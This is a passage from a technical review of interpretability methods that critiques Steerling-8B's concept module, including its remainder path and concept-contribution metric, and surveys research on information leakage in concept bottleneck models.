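The remainder is a path around the latents with as many dimensions as the hidden state, so the latents are not a cut under the graph criterion. Making the module sparse doesn't remove this path. In mid-training, a second training stage of 150 billion tokens, Guide Labs limited the module to the 32 strongest labelled latents and the 128 strongest discovered ones at each position. The remainder now includes anything the excluded latents would have contributed.

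In an earlier description by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the module had no remainder path and passed only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ to the output matrix. They wrote that every prediction must go through concepts, which is correct for that design if discovered latents count as concepts. Madsen and colleagues still describe the module as routing every prediction through an explicit concept representation, but that representation now includes the remainder.

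### An identity that holds for any directions

Take a hidden state of $(3, 1)$ and a token with output weights $(1, 1)$, so that the logit is 4. Suppose that the module has a single latent, with direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 0.5. The latent contributes 0.5 to the logit, and the remainder, $(2.5, 1)$, contributes 3.5. The other rows of the table keep the activation at 0.5 but use a different direction:

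| Direction | Direction × 0.5 | Remainder | Latent's contribution | Remainder's contribution | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (2.5, 1) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| (−4, 2) | (−2, 1) | (5, 0) | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| (6, 2) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The contributions sum to 4 in every row because the remainder is defined as whatever brings the total to 4. If the latent's label is "sports", we can't tell from the sum which of the four directions, if any, has something to do with sports.

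The identity doesn't depend on Steerling's training either. Anyone could split every logit of an ordinary language model just as exactly, using random directions and activations for its last hidden state or a post-hoc SAE on that state, as long as the sum includes the remainder.

### What an edit does to the remainder

Suppose someone edits the labelled latents, which changes $\hat{k}$ to $\hat{k}^*$. If the module then recomputes the remainder from its definition, $W$ receives

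$$\hat{k}^* + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k}^* - \hat{u}) = h$$

The new remainder absorbs the whole edit, and no logit changes. For the edit to have any effect, the experimenter has to hold the remainder at its old value:

$$\hat{k}^* + \hat{u} + \varepsilon = h + (\hat{k}^* - \hat{k})$$

The logit for $y$ then changes by $(\hat{k}^* - \hat{k}) \cdot W_y$. In the first row of the table, if we switch the latent off and recompute the remainder, the remainder grows to $(3, 1)$, so the logit stays at 4. If we keep the old remainder of $(2.5, 1)$, the logit drops to 3.5, as the explanation predicted.

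Madsen and colleagues correctly conclude that an additive bottleneck satisfies the agreement condition with a tolerance of zero, but the derivation uses only the linearity of $W$. The same prediction would be exact for $(0, 1)$, for $(-4, 2)$, and for a random direction in a model with no concept module. No set of latents can fail this test, so passing it isn't evidence that Steerling's latents are better than arbitrary ones. Guide Labs' steering method is a harder test because it adds a latent's direction in earlier layers, and later layers can change its effect.

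The nativeness condition is also in doubt. Deleting both of the module's networks from the finished model and sending $h$ straight to $W$ would leave the outputs unchanged. The latents take part in the computation only in that the module subtracts them and adds them back.

### Making the remainder costly to use

If Steerling's latents matter more than random directions would, the reason must be its training. Madsen and colleagues warn of residual domination, where the remainder carries most of the prediction and leaves the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Countermeasures include training the discovered latents to reproduce whatever the labelled ones leave out and applying dropout to the remainder.

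Dropout sets parts of a vector to zero at random during training. In its usual form, each entry becomes zero with probability $p$ and otherwise grows by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, which keeps its average the same. Applied to the remainder, this adds noise to the logit with variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \sum_i (\varepsilon_i W_{y,i})^2$$

The noise from dropout makes predictions worse, and the model can reduce it by moving information from the remainder into the latents. Guide Labs used a dropout rate of 0.1 in pretraining and raised it to 0.3 in mid-training, which multiplies the variance of the noise by almost four for the same remainder. In the first row of the table, the standard deviation of the noise would rise from 0.9 to 1.8. Even at a rate of 0.3, most of the remainder gets through at every training step, so the model can still rely on it.

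Guide Labs also tried removing the remainder, in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The output then depended only on the latents, as in the 2025 design, so the share of the prediction they accounted for was 1.0 by construction. But the model lost enough capability that Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder.

That experiment may overstate how much capability a model loses without a remainder. To save memory, Guide Labs stores the directions of the discovered latents as a product of two thin matrices with rank 256. The discovered latents can therefore only produce vectors in a 256-dimensional subspace of the hidden state's space, which had 2,304 dimensions in these experiments. Everything outside that subspace has to come from the labelled latents or the remainder. Madsen and colleagues found that the low rank did not reduce capability, but their standard configuration for such comparisons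 includes a remainder, which could compensate for the low rank. Without a remainder, a higher rank might help considerably. The loss evidently depends on such details, because Ismail and colleagues, who describe a module with no remainder, reported benchmark curves that almost overlapped with those of ordinary models.

### Measuring how much the latents contribute

Since the split is always exact, what matters is how large each part is. Madsen and colleagues measure this with concept contribution:

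$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

The measure, averaged over predictions on held-out text, rose from 0.62 early in pretraining to 0.851 at the end, then to 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning. By this measure, the remainder is therefore fairly small in the finished model, and the extreme case in which it dominates did not occur.

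However, the formula combines labelled and discovered latents, and it ignores signs. The following invented cases all have a logit of 4 and a concept contribution of 0.875, almost the same as Steerling's after mid-training:

| Labelled latents | Discovered latents | Remainder | Concept contribution | Labelled latents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
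| 11 | −10 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.46 |

In the first case, the labels account for most of the prediction. In the second, they account for an eighth of it, and most of the rest comes from latents that had no label when training began. In the third, the two groups of latents nearly cancel each other out, so the remainder makes up three quarters of the logit despite the high score.

With a concept contribution of 0.876, the labelled latents' share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.876. There is reason to expect the discovered latents to account for much of this contribution, because they make up 128 of the 160 latents that can be active at a position and their training target is everything in the hidden state that the labelled latents miss. Even the perfect score of the model without a remainder could come entirely from discovered latents. The equation for the logit already has separate terms for the two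 groups, so reporting their shares separately would require no new experiment.

Concept contribution is also computed for one token's logit at a time, whereas a model's choice depends on differences between logits. Suppose the latents contribute 3.5 to both "plays" and "played", while the remainder contributes 0.5 to "plays" and −0.5 to "played". Concept contribution is 0.875 for both tokens, but the model's preference for "plays" comes entirely from the remainder.

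The trend with scale is upwards. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models across three orders of magnitude of compute, fitted curves to their concept contributions, and extrapolated to the 8B model:

| Curve fitted to | Variation explained | Value at unlimited scale | Prediction for 8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 50% | 1.000 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Parameters and tokens separately | 88% | 0.864 | 0.844 | 0.876 |

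The paper describes concept contribution as rising toward one, which matches the first curve. The second curve fits the small models much better, and it levels off with about 14% left for the remainder, however large the model gets. The 8B model's concept contribution is already slightly above that ceiling, though within the margin of error. There isn't yet enough data to tell whether scale would eventually make the remainder negligible.

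### Classifiers with side channels

Researchers who build image classifiers have studied the same problem for longer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts labelled concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and then predicts the class "cat" from those concepts alone. If the concepts don't determine the class, accuracy drops, so many designs add a side channel that carries unlabelled information to the class predictor.

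*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a classifier depends on its side channel. It replaces the channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as the channel's average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the fraction of inputs for which the predicted class stays the same. For Steerling, the equivalent would be to replace the remainder with its average and count how often the predicted token changes. That would detect the "plays" and "played" case, which concept contribution misses.

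The score's error margin is also easy to calculate, though Debot and Marra miscalculate it. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

Classifiers trained only for accuracy had low scores, even where the concepts were sufficient for the task. Using a simple formula for the final step doesn't help, because if one neuron in the side channel encodes the class, a linear layer can put all its weight on that neuron. The layer is readable, but its weights show only that the answer came from the side channel.

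A linear final step can force the model to use the side channel. Debot and Marra give the example of a class that applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this, because if each concept alone raises the score, both together raise it further. The model has to compute the combination elsewhere and send it through the side channel. Steerling's output matrix is also linear, so if a word fits text that is either formal or humorous but not both, labelled latents for "formal" and "humorous" can't produce the right logits on their own, even if both are perfectly accurate. The rest has to come from other latents or the remainder.

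To reduce this dependence, Debot and Marra add a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side channel. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty also shifted the largest weights from side-channel neurons to concepts such as gray hair. Dropout on the side channel reduced the dependence less, and only as far as was possible without hurting accuracy. The same may be true of Steerling, since its dropout doesn't train the model to stop using information that it can't get any other way.

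Debot and Marra also argue that making a side channel independent of the concepts is not enough, because the channel can still carry other information that determines the answer. During mid-training, Guide Labs penalized statistical dependence between the remainder and the labelled latents. By this argument, the penalty may stop the remainder from duplicating the labelled latents, but it doesn't limit how much the prediction relies on the remainder.

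### Dropping the whole channel

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta et al., 2025) uses dropout much more aggressively, switching off the entire side channel at random during training. The paper reports that a rate of about 0.8 is a good default. Its measure of reliance, Concept Channel Importance, compares how much the concepts and the side channel each improve the predictions, averaged over the cases where the other is present and absent. The paper recommends keeping the concepts' share above one half.

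In one task, Kalampalikis and colleagues classify images of clothing using concepts that are too coarse, such as "tops", which doesn't separate T-shirts from pullovers. A classifier given the correct concepts reached only 60% accuracy. Their model reached 57% without a side channel and 92% with one, about the same as an unrestricted network. The model therefore needs the side channel to classify roughly a third of the images correctly, but they consider it interpretable by their threshold.

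Accuracy alone did not reveal this reliance on the side channel. In a bird-recognition task, removing up to 55% of the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged because the side channel made up for them. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the concepts' share fell below one half once about 40% of the concepts were missing, whereas with a rate of 0.8 it stayed above one half with only 10% of them left.

### A remainder that responds to edits

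When someone corrects a concept in the model of Kalampalikis and colleagues, the side channel keeps its old value, as Steerling's remainder must for an edit to work. Recomputing the remainder by subtraction would cancel the edit. But the unchanged side channel may still carry information that contradicts the correction.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a third. Their model treats the concept scores $z_c$ and the side-channel scores $z_r$ as draws from one joint normal distribution. When a user sets all the concepts to new values $z_c^*$, the average of the side-channel scores moves to

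$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c^* - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the averages before the edit, and the $\Sigma$ matrices describe how the scores vary together. If there is one concept and one side-channel score, and the side-channel score typically moves half as far as the concept, then raising the concept by 2 raises the side-channel score by 1. If the two are unrelated, raising the concept doesn't change the side-channel score.

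Marcou and colleagues raised accuracy from 68% to 92% by adding such a side channel to a model that classified 50 kinds of animals using only 9 of the 85 original concepts. In the bird task with an incomplete set of concepts, the model still responded to corrections when the side channel had 20 dimensions. But with 500 dimensions, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy unless training also rewarded accurate predictions after corrections. Steerling's remainder is as wide as its hidden state, so an edit that shifts a logit by exactly the predicted amount may still leave the chosen token unchanged.

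Updating the side channel is useful when a user wants to correct a mistake, since a corrected concept is evidence about other properties of the image. It is less useful for explanation, because the edit then changes both the concept and everything that tends to accompany it, so the result no longer isolates what the concept contributed. Holding the remainder fixed is a better way to measure that contribution.

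### The case for reporting the remainder

Guide Labs has good reasons to keep a remainder. No fixed list of labelled concepts captures everything in a text, and the model without a remainder was noticeably weaker. Forcing all information through the latents could also distort them, because they might have to carry information that the labelled concepts don't capture. Kalampalikis and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In the bird task, adding a side channel to an ordinary concept bottleneck model raised the accuracy of its concept predictions from 80.9% to 82.8%. They suggest that the model no longer had to trade concept accuracy against class accuracy. On the coarse clothing task, however, the same model's concept accuracy fell slightly. Still, a remainder that the developers measure and report is better than information hidden in a latent labelled "sports".

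A remainder term makes the split and the effect of an edit exact for any choice of directions, so this exactness can't support the statement that human-understandable concepts explain Steerling's outputs. That statement depends on whether the labels are correct and how much of each prediction the labelled latents account for. Concept contribution doesn't establish the labelled latents' share, because it counts discovered latents with no verified meaning the same way as labelled ones. Reporting that share separately, along with how often the model still chooses the same token when the remainder is switched off, would support a stronger coverage claim.

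## Information that latents carry beyond their labels

A latent labelled "sports" can be active on exactly the texts that are about sports and still carry other information. If its activation is always slightly stronger when the athletes are women, later layers can use that strength to choose between "he" and "she". Leakage is information that a latent carries but its label does not describe. Unlike a bypass or a remainder term, leakage passes through the latents, so it can occur even when every formal guarantee about in-path bottlenecks holds.

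Most of the evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict labelled concepts and then predict the class from them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this. If training encodes signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the information about spread.

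### Telling odd from even with useless concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and described three ways to train them. In independent training, the classifier learns from the correct concept labels and only later receives the concept predictor's output. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the classifier then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

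$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much concept accuracy counts. In 2021, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found leakage in jointly trained models, and Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found it in sequentially trained ones.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A classifier that used only whether each concept was true could do no better than guess, but the model was right about 69% of the time.

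It succeeded because the concept values were probabilities. An 8 and a 1 both get a low probability of being a 3, but the two probabilities differ, and the classifier can learn from the difference. When Lockhart and colleagues ran the same task, accuracy was 67.3% with the probabilities and 50.5% after they rounded each one to 0 or 1.

They also built a simpler dataset of points in a plane that form four clusters. The table shows how leakage arises in this dataset, assuming for simplicity that the concept predictor applies a sigmoid (a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1) to each point's vertical coordinate.

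| Cluster centre | Correct concept | Class | Soft value | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The concept is true for half of each class, so it doesn't help predict the class, but its soft value identifies the cluster and therefore the class. In the experiment, accuracy was 85.6% with soft values and 49.5% with rounded ones. The concept predictor learned without any information about the classes, so training did not reward it for encoding class information. The leakage occurred because the predictor preserved some of the geometry of the input.

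Rounding also discards information that a reader might consider legitimate. In another dataset from Lockhart and colleagues, every point of one class lies where the concept is ambiguous, so the predictor's uncertainty is a good clue to the class. They kept this clue by running the predictor repeatedly with random neurons switched off and averaging the rounded answers. Accuracy on the ambiguous data rose from 51.9% with plain rounding to 95.2%, while accuracy on the four clusters stayed at chance.

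### How much a sparse layer can carry

The strength of a latent in a sparse layer can leak information in the same way as a soft concept value. In the smaller TopK language models of Takahashi and colleagues, 64 of 1,024 coordinates are active at each position. There are about $2^{341}$ ways to choose them, so the choice can convey up to about 341 bits. If each strength is a 16-bit number, the strengths can convey up to 1,024 more bits. An explanation that lists only the active latents therefore leaves out about three quarters of the layer's capacity.

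Sign adds one more bit per active latent where a design allows negative values. The ParityTransformer has 48 active latents per token, so a label that ignores sign omits up to 48 bits. (Its opposite signs mostly have unrelated meanings.)

A codebook layer removes both strength and sign, because each code contributes the same vector whenever it is active. Only the choice of codes remains. For 8 codes out of 10,000, the number of possible choices is

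$$\binom{10000}{8} = \frac{10000 \times 9999 \times \cdots \times 9993}{8!} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{27}$$

and the base-2 logarithm of this gives the limit of about 91 bits per attention head. A head would reach that limit only if it used every combination equally often.

Some of those bits can still be leakage. Suppose the 10,000 codes have only 1,000 distinct labels, each shared by ten codes. Someone who reads the labels can't tell which of the ten is active, but later layers can use that information. With 8 active codes, the labels omit up to $8 \log_2 10 \approx 27$ bits.

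Sparsity also lets the choice of active latents carry information beyond their labels, even if every latent has a unique label and is active only when that label is true. If 20 of the labels are true of a word in its context, the layer can still activate only 8 latents. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 out of 20, so the choice can carry about 17 bits that aren't in the labels. In a TopK layer, the "sports" latent is active only if its score is among the k highest. Its activation therefore depends on the other latents' scores too, and so carries information about the rest of the text.

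### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, $I(a; b)$, which is the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. Let $c_i$ be the correct value of concept $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ the model's value for it, and $y$ the class. Their concepts-task leakage is the extra information that the model's value has about the class, as a share of the class's entropy $H(y)$ (the average number of bits it takes to specify the class):

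$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the example with four clusters, the correct concept reveals nothing about the class. If the clusters don't overlap, the soft value reveals the class completely, so the leakage is 1. Rounding the soft value reduces the leakage to 0.

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that the model's concept values have about each other. Parisini and colleagues first put the mutual information of two values on a scale from 0 to 1:

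$$s(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

They then compare the result for the model's values with the result for the correct ones:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ s(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - s(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

If "black wings" and "black tail" are independent in the data but their predicted values rise and fall together, this score is positive. Such redundancy can help a model recover from a mistake in one concept.

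Concept accuracy can't replace these measures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models jointly on images of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$, and both predicted every concept and class correctly. When given the correct concepts in place of its own predictions, the first model did as well as a classifier trained on correct concepts, while the second did 67 percentage points worse. The second model's concept predictions were all correct when rounded, but its class predictions depended on their exact values. Both leakage scores were higher for this model.

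Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Interconcept leakage was usually a slightly weaker predictor.

Concepts-task leakage examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that is spread over several. If the class depends on whether two latents have the same value, each latent alone may reveal nothing. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring all the concepts together:

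$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Leakage is how much information a model's predicted concepts add about the class once all the correct concepts are known. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training one classifier on the correct concepts and another on both the correct and predicted concepts, then comparing their losses. In synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate rose and fell with the true amount in nearly all configurations. But some estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information.

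### Whether the bottleneck was ever there

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a latent for containing its concept, but nothing in the objective penalises it for containing other information. In statistical terms, the loss makes the latent *sufficient* for its concept but not *minimal*. A latent could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept can be read from it.

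Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a penalty for everything in a latent that its concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty grows with

$$\big(f_j(x) - g(c_j)\big)^2, \qquad g(1) = 3, \quad g(0) = -3$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the latent's value for image $x$ before the model adds random noise to it. If the penalty reaches zero, the latent has only two possible values, one for each answer. The noise also makes small deviations harder for later layers to use.

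To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then measured how much the latents reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the correct concepts already revealed. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with minimal ones that have the strongest penalty:

| Dataset | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
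|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects in varied positions) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple 3D scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animal species) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows support their paper's title. The ordinary models predicted the concepts perfectly but got nearly all their accuracy from information outside them. On CIFAR-10, however, the remedy removed only about a twentieth of the measured leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult on more varied data.

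Their leakage measure also depends on which properties the researchers choose to test. On Shapes3D, they tested the colours of the floor and the walls. With the weakest penalty, leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy at naming the object's shape was still 100%. Models restricted to binary concepts manage only 29.7% on this task, so the latents must still have carried information about the shape.

The ordinary Shapes3D model also leaked 20.6% of the information about the scene's orientation, which is irrelevant to the task. As in the experiments of Lockhart and colleagues, information can leak without any incentive, but here even the weakest penalty eliminated the leak.

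### Shuffled labels and returned answers

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tests how much a model's accuracy depends on what its concepts mean. Park randomly reassigns the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a train might get the labels for an apple, and retrains the model. The labels still occur together as often as before, but they contain no information about the image. If the model predicts classes through the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should drop to chance.

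On CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1%, models that pass on only binary concepts scored 1.0%. A model with correlated random concept scores reached 5.0%. A *label-free* model, which learns its concepts from an image–text model instead of human annotations, scored 65.3% without the correct labels and 64.8% with them.

The label-free model's classifier takes continuous values and rescales each concept to a standard spread, which probably amplifies small differences between images, whatever the concept is supposed to mean. To run the test, Park had to disable a filter that would have removed every shuffled concept, so a developer using the normal procedure would have noticed the problem. The result still shows that this model's accuracy is not evidence that its concepts are correct.

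In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) use a test that doesn't require retraining. They round a model's concept predictions to yes or no and feed the rounded values to its classifier. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so a drop in accuracy means that the classifier was using other information in the original values.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested models on telling apart two types of cartoon robot. Giving the label-free model the correct values for concepts written by a language model lowered its accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. When an image–text model had labelled the concepts, correct values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the models' own answers and feeding them back caused similar drops, so most of the harm came from rounding rather than the corrections. With the concepts that actually determine a robot's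 type, correct values raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. The drops with automated concepts also appeared on two real datasets.

### Limiting leakage in training

In joint training, the simplest way to reduce leakage is to increase $\lambda$. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. When $\lambda$ exceeded about 10, the model either learned the task poorly or started to leak more again. Increasing $\lambda$ helped less when the concept values were unbounded scores instead of probabilities, because such scores leave more room for other information.

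Independent training prevents the classifier from learning from leaked information, because the classifier is trained only on correct concept labels. When Parisini and colleagues combined it with binary (*hard*) concepts, both of their leakage scores were close to zero on every dataset they tried. They say such models have no leakage by construction, but Makonnen and colleagues, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, say hard concepts also leak, though less.

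Both statements can be true if the training methods differ. Suppose a predictor for "black wings" wrongly answers no for one species of crow and is right about all other birds. Its answers are only 0 and 1, but the mistake helps identify the crow. A classifier can learn to use this mistake if it is trained on the predicted answers rather than the correct labels. With a hundred concepts, it can combine many such mistakes.

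Hard concepts reduce accuracy only slightly when the concept list is nearly complete. In Park's bird experiments, which used 112 concepts, the hard model reached 67.3% accuracy and the soft one 67.5%. When important concepts are missing, the drop can be as large as in Almudévar and colleagues' first two datasets.

#### Steerling's training losses

Steerling-8B most resembles a jointly trained soft model, because its concept activations lie between 0 and 1 and Madsen and colleagues optimise interpretability together with language modelling. To get labels for the concept loss, they built Atlas, a system that has annotated over a trillion tokens. Atlas labels text in chunks. A chunk's label doesn't specify how strong a latent should be on each word, so any variation within the chunk is information beyond the label.

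Results from classifiers suggest that such a model will leak, but those classifiers are image models with far fewer concepts. Steerling also has discovered latents and a remainder that can carry what the labels miss, which may reduce the pressure on labelled latents to carry it. However, dropout on the remainder encourages the model to move information into the latents, including the labelled ones, so higher concept contribution could come partly from leakage.

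Guide Labs' independence loss addresses a different problem. It penalises statistical dependence between the remainder and the labelled latents, so a labelled latent can still contain information about gender as long as the remainder doesn't. An earlier kind of generative concept model had a similar limitation. Its *orthogonality loss* pushed the directions of unlabelled and labelled concepts towards right angles, but two latents with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ satisfy that loss perfectly even if they always have the same activation and so carry the same information.

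Teacher forcing is a more direct countermeasure. During training, the later part of the model receives the correct concept values instead of the predicted ones, so it can't learn to rely on hidden detail in the predictions. Park added a loss of this kind to three classifiers, which raised their average accuracy during concept corrections by one to two percentage points and left their other scores essentially unchanged.

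In a module like Steerling's, the effect of teacher forcing depends on how the remainder is computed. If the module recomputed the remainder after substituting the correct concept values, the remainder would cancel them, just as it cancels an edit, apart from the noise that dropout adds. For teacher forcing to have a substantial effect, the module would have to keep the remainder it computed from the predicted concepts, and that remainder could contain the missing information.

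### The objection to training for interpretability

A forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release objects to the concept loss as an obvious case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. The worry is that optimisation can make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

Some evidence from classifiers supports this worry. The 3D-shapes model that Parisini and colleagues trained with a low $\lambda$ predicted the concepts perfectly, as the concept loss trained it to do, but based its class predictions on something else. Checking the concept loss alone would not have revealed this problem.

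One reply is that post-hoc explanation has the same problem in a worse form. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training never ties a model's variables to human labels, so post-hoc tools have to explain a model that was not built to be explained. A concept loss at least creates such a tie. It also differs from training a model to satisfy a monitor, because the target is a description of the input text, such as "sports", that people can check on new text, rather than a verdict on whether the model is behaving well.

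The post's concern about causal effects is also only partly right. Each labelled latent in Steerling has an exact contribution to every logit if the remainder stays fixed, and the concept loss doesn't change that. But the loss can hide the fact that a label is wrong or incomplete. A latent may predict "sports" accurately on test data but affect the output mainly through other information it encodes.

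The most useful response is to keep some tests out of training. A model trained to match concept labels should get credit for staying accurate when its answers are rounded, or for losing accuracy when the training labels are shuffled, rather than for matching the labels. A low concept loss does not guarantee either test result. If developers began to optimise for these tests too, they would need new ones.

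### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage is not always bad. Real concept lists are almost never complete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. To be accurate, the classifier also needs information that those concepts leave out.

The proposal is to aim for *benign leakage*. It assumes that each concept representation $\hat{C}_i$ has two parts: $\bar{C}_i$, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and $R_i$, which holds everything else. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

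$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the class, $R$ is all the $R_i$ together, and the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The first condition, *sufficiency*, requires the extra parts to contain everything relevant that the concepts leave out. The second, *localisation*, requires the information specific to concept $i$ to be in the part that a correction changes.

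Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalizes wrong class predictions made after every concept has been set to its correct value. This is teacher forcing in a model that also has an extra channel. In one experiment on birds, the model had only 22 concepts, plus 500 unlabelled activations. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without leakage, and its concept predictions were almost as good as that model's. Correcting its concepts also improved its accuracy.

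The leaky model also seemed to use the concepts in the same way as the leak-free one. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models and found that 4.31 were the same on average. Two leak-free models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the additional loss shared only 2.01 with the leak-free one.

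Hundreds of unlabelled activations with small weights can together outweigh five with large weights, so this comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The two models differ in accuracy by 26 percentage points, so the unlabelled activations evidently matter a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts then only partly explain the prediction, but points out that a leak-free model with the same incomplete list of concepts can't explain more and is much less accurate.

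The defence is persuasive for information in a separate, visible channel. Such leakage lowers coverage, one of the five conditions for a faithful explanation, and the developers can report by how much. The defence applies much less well to a single latent whose value is one number. If the strength of a "sports" latent also encodes gender, there is no separate $R_i$, and setting the latent to zero removes both kinds of information. The label is then misleading even if the model is accurate.

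Espinosa Zarlenga also connects the argument to SAEs. Localisation can serve as a formal version of *monosemanticity*, the goal that each latent respond to just one concept. On this view, SAE researchers already accept that a model contains more than the concepts they can name, and they try to confine each concept to a known place.

### Layers without predefined concepts

Codebook models, TopK language models and the ParityTransformer have no concept loss, which corresponds to joint training with $\lambda = 0$, and people label their latents after training. These models therefore can't learn to satisfy a concept loss while depending on something else. Leakage here means that the description is incomplete, and a better description can fix it without changing the model. For example, if the sports latent is stronger for women's sports, people can add that to its label.

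The capacity calculations apply unchanged to these layers, since they depend only on the number of latents and the values they can take. Almudévar and colleagues' central argument also applies, that a label which predicts when a latent is active shows at most that the latent contains the labelled property, not that it contains nothing else. Information about orientation leaked in their image models even though it did not help with the task, so there is little reason to expect a language model's latents to be free of extra information by default.

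How much these layers leak in practice has to be inferred, because the measures of Parisini and colleagues and of Makonnen and colleagues need the correct value of every concept on every input, which an unsupervised layer doesn't have. An annotator could supply these values by reading each label and deciding, for every token, whether the latent should be active. With the next token as $y$, the conditional measure would then give the information that the latents have about the prediction beyond their labels. But the annotator's errors would count as leakage, and a layer with 32,768 latents would need that many judgements for every token.

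The test with returned answers is easier to adapt. A researcher could set every active latent to its average strength when active, leave the others at zero, and measure how much the model's loss rises. With a codebook layer, the loss would not change, because the codes already have a fixed strength. In the other designs, a large rise would mean that the later layers depend on how strong the latents are, which a list of active labels doesn't include. The test would not detect information carried by which of several latents with the same label is active. To check for that, the researcher could swap active latents for others with the same label and see whether the prediction changes.

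## How latents get their labels, and how the labels are tested

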